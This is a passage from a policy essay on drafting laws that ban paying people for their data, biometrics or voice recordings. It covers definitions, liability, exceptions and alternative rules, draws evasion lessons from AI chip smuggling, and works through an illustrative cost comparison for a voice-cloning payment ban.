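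Companies will also invent payments that no drafter thought of. California's code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, requires courts to disregard steps taken to avoid the definition of a sale, including contracts that remove the payment but leave one party "obtaining something of value or use". Brazil's regulator used similar reasoning when it rejected the referral scheme for iris scans.

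Neither Virginia's law nor Maryland's addresses mergers, and both would let a bankrupt company's fingerprint records pass to whoever bought its assets, which is what Pay By Touch's customers feared. A drafter could allow the transfer only if the new owner keeps the old company's promises and people can delete their data before the transfer.

### Who should be liable

American law punishes everyone in a kidney sale, including the seller. A ban on selling one's own data or voice should not punish the seller, because she is often the only witness with a reason to complain, and the threat of prosecution keeps her quiet. If she faces no penalty and may keep the money, the buyer risks being reported with every purchase. Some people might then sell and report the buyer to collect twice, but buyers' fear of this would discourage the trade.

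This argument doesn't apply to companies that sell other people's data. New Jersey's law, in force since 30 June 2026, bars data brokers from selling or licensing sensitive data, and also covers businesses that collect it directly from customers, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026). If the ban didn't cover licensing, a broker could rent out a list instead of selling it.

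The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that New Jersey's ban applies to "all individuals or legal entities", however few people's data they hold. Maryland's act mostly applies to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, or 10,000 if data sales bring in over a fifth of their revenue, so a broker selling the movements of 9,000 soldiers could escape it. New Jersey's wording is safer, but a drafter who copies it should add an exemption for people selling their own data.

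The New Jersey penalty is $50,000 for each record sold, offered for sale or licensed. A broker who charges 12 cents a record, the lowest price the Duke researchers paid, would lose money on average if the state penalised more than about one in 400,000 of the records he sold. But only the state's attorney general can bring a case, as Cozen O'Connor's *New Jersey’s New Data Broker Law is Expensive, Expansive, and Effective Immediately* explains, so the penalty won't deter brokers unless that office looks for violations.

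Buyers can do some of the checking. After Virginia passed its location ban, the law firm Proskauer (2026) advised companies that acquire location data to review where the data came from and what suppliers promise in their contracts. A law that made buyers liable for skipping these checks would give more of them a reason to follow that advice.

### Which exceptions to allow

Most bans on sale let people recover the expenses of giving, as American kidney donors can. Someone who records her voice for three hours has few expenses, perhaps a bus fare and some lost wages. This exception does little harm if the law requires receipts or sets a low cap. Otherwise, a company could pay her $600 and call it expenses.

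An exception for research has a stronger justification, since medical data can save lives, and Maryland's act exempts identifiable information that researchers use under the federal rules on human subjects. But a buyer can easily promise to use data only for research. Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* (2025) describes a lawsuit by two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who recorded for an anonymous client that turned out to be the AI company Lovo. They allege that Lovo promised to use the recordings only for academic research, then sold clones of their voices. An exception could require ethics committee approval and bar the use of the recordings in commercial products.

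The exception for transfers that a person directs caused much of the argument over California's AB 1542. Maryland's act has one too. Under that act, accepting broad terms of use isn't consent, and neither is agreement obtained through a deceptive design. But those limits are in the definition of consent, while the exception refers only to a consumer who "directs" a disclosure, so a company could argue that clicking a vague button counts. A drafter should apply the same limits to "directs" as to "consent."

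Security exceptions also need careful wording. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that Virginia may still let some organisations sell precise location data to prevent fraud, security incidents or "any illegal activities". Read broadly, that last phrase could allow the sale of a whole city's location data to the police.

### Rules that may do the job without a ban

Six weaker rules could replace a ban or work alongside one, but each addresses only some of the reasons for banning a sale.

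| Rule | Reason for a ban that it answers | Reason that it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Sellers can't foresee future uses, and permanent sales cost them control | Harm during the term, and pressure to renew |
| Right to withdraw | Sellers misunderstand the deal or regret it | Effects on models already trained |
| Minimum pay | Sellers are too weak to bargain | Harm to outsiders, and poor people's need for the money |
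| Collective contract | Employers press unwilling people to sell | Harm to outsiders and to people who have no union |
| Approved buyers | The thing is dangerous in the wrong hands | Sellers' poverty, and misuse by approved buyers |
| Liability for misuse | Particular uses hurt sellers or strangers | Harm that nobody can trace, or that the company can't afford to repay |

Maryland gives people the right to withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it, and the company must then stop processing their data within 30 days. This helps little once a model has been trained on a recording.

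Minimum pay would not protect everyone in the earlier example of Ann and Ben. If the company had to pay each person at least $50, it would buy only from Ann. She would break even instead of losing $45. Ben would get nothing and still lose about $270 worth of privacy, because Ann's data reveal so much about him.

A union can refuse terms that a voice actor could not refuse alone. But many voice actors are freelancers, and American competition law generally stops freelancers from agreeing on prices, so a legislature would probably have to exempt them.

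A law can also list prohibited buyers instead of approved ones. Venable reports that Maryland has restricted certain data sales to government units that enforce civil immigration law. That addresses one of the concerns behind AB 1542 without affecting other sales.

Liability for misuse most directly addresses cases like those of Lehrman and Sage. The court dismissed most of their trademark claims and some of their copyright claims, partly because copyright protects a recording and not the sound of a voice. It let their claims under state publicity and consumer law proceed. A company may also be unable to pay, as Clearview was. Vermont now requires registered data brokers to hold a $20,000 bond against liabilities, which might cover one victim but not the millions of people in a database.

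None of the six rules satisfies someone who thinks that payment itself spoils a gift or insults the person, because that objection supports either a ban or no rule at all.

### How bans fail

The best recent evidence on evasion concerns AI chips, whose sale to China the United States has restricted since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

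Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the shipments in indictments and news reports, then scaled up the total on the assumption that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each seemed to sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, although both methods used some of the same news reports. An earlier estimate, in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) from the Washington think tank CNAS, was even less certain, putting the number for 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

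Judging the controls also requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without them, which nobody can observe. Prices give a hint, since Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For people who buy them, the ban works somewhat like a tax of 50% to 100%.

A high black-market price therefore doesn't show by itself whether a ban is working. It may only mean that the ban has made the product scarce, as intended. If the quantity sold illegally also rises, that is a sign of failure, because the high price is attracting new suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from about 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, partly because Washington had tightened the rules.

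When trade moves abroad, a neighbouring country starts buying more than it can use. American prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers, more than it had room to store or use, and that most went on to China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes another alleged scheme that used false paperwork and third countries.

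Inspections can miss smuggling. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, inspectors at a count of 2,107 servers saw non-working dummies because the real machines had already gone to China. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal when Epoch published the estimate.

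Data sales leave even less to inspect, since no recordings are stored in a warehouse. Evidence that a ban has moved the trade elsewhere would have to come from the buyers, who could report where the people in their data live. Those reports would show, for example, whether companies in a state that bans payment for face scans are training on scans from poorer countries instead.

Supply hardly falls if companies have only renamed the payment, so a company that scans as many irises after a ban as before it is probably still paying people. Regulators could also watch for growth in "expenses", prizes and referral bonuses.

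Large companies can respond to a ban on selling data by using the data in-house instead. Reported sales then drop, but advertisers can still target people as precisely as before, and large companies buy small ones that hold a lot of data. The remedy is to limit how companies use data, as Maryland does, because a stricter definition of sale wouldn't help.

### A ban on paying for voices, worked through

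A state bill that forbids companies to pay people for voice recordings used in cloning can't simply borrow a privacy law's definition of biometric data. Virginia's definition excludes audio recordings and any data generated from them. New Jersey counts biometric data as sensitive only if someone processes them to identify a person, according to InfoLawGroup's *State Bans on Sales of Sensitive Data*, and a clone imitates a speaker without identifying her.

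The bill must also cover payments labeled as being for something else. A publisher could pay a narrator for an audiobook and nominally get the right to clone her voice for free. A clause like California's would let a court treat the two as one deal.

All the figures below are invented. Each year 10,000 people sell recordings. A replica stays useful for ten years and earns the speaker $100 a year, or $1,000 in all. Companies use one replica in ten in a way the speaker would have refused, starting in the first year. Each misuse costs the speaker and the people it misleads $2,000 a year for as long as it lasts.

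With no new rule, sellers earn $10 million and misuse costs $20 million. The state could choose one of three responses:

- A consent rule makes companies list their uses and get a signature. It cuts the misuse rate from 10% to 7% and costs $1 million to enforce.
- A two-year limit lets contented speakers renew. The other 1,000 leave after two years, so each misuse costs $4,000 instead of $20,000. Enforcement costs $2 million.
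- A full ban stops most sales, but 500 people still sell through foreign websites, where the misuse rate is 20%. Enforcement costs $2 million.

In the last column of the table, the one changed assumption is that companies that misuse a voice ignore the licence's end date. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Sellers' fees | Cost of misuse | Enforcement | Net result | Net result if misusers ignore the end date |
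|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Consent rule | 10.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Two-year limit | 9.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +3.2 | −12.8 |
| Full ban | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

If companies obey the end date, the two-year limit is easily the best rule. If those that misuse voices keep using them after that date, the limit becomes the worst rule and the ban becomes the best. The two rules work equally well when about 42% of the misusing companies ignore the date. A legislator can't rank them without knowing what share of those companies would ignore it, and the companies most likely to ignore an end date are probably the ones that misuse voices.

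The ban's lead in the last column could easily disappear, because the ban forbids payment but not cloning. If companies replaced 750 of the lost voices with clones made from podcasts or donated recordings, and misused a tenth of those clones, the ban would do no better than the consent rule.

If companies misused 1% of voices instead of 10%, the state would do best to pass no law, because enforcement would cost more than it saved.

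The sums leave out what companies and their customers gain from replicas, which makes the ban look better than it is. They also leave out objections that aren't about harm.

### What to measure, and when the ban should end

The example suggests that, before it votes, the state should find out how many people sell their voices, what they earn, how often companies misuse a voice and how many companies stop using it when a licence ends. Researchers would need to measure the same things afterwards, preferably also in a neighbouring state without the rule, since fees and misuse may change for other reasons.

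Measuring misuse takes a fairly large survey. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate from a 7% rate, researchers would need answers from about 1,350 sellers before the rule and another 1,350 after it. Checking end dates is cheaper. An inspector could pose as a customer and order a reading of a script from each of 100 replicas whose licences have ended, choosing companies that speakers have complained about. The result would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

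After a ban, the state should also count voice clones made from unpaid recordings, voices bought abroad and complaints from speakers. It should ask former sellers how they replaced the money. If many borrowed it, the ban has left them in what Radin called the double bind.

An expiry date would force the legislature to look at these results. It makes sense when the evidence is thin and the technology is changing, as is the case for voices. But companies may wait for a short ban to end, and a busy legislature may let a useful ban lapse by accident.

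A five-year term would be reasonable for the voice rule, with a public report due after four years. Licences signed in the first two years would have ended by then, so reviewers could check whether companies had stopped using those voices.

Whether a ban expires by default should depend on which mistake is harder to undo, ending it too early or keeping it too long. A ban on paying people for their voices mostly costs them income, so it should lapse unless lawmakers renew it. A limit on selling iris scans should continue until lawmakers vote to end it, because people can't replace their irises.
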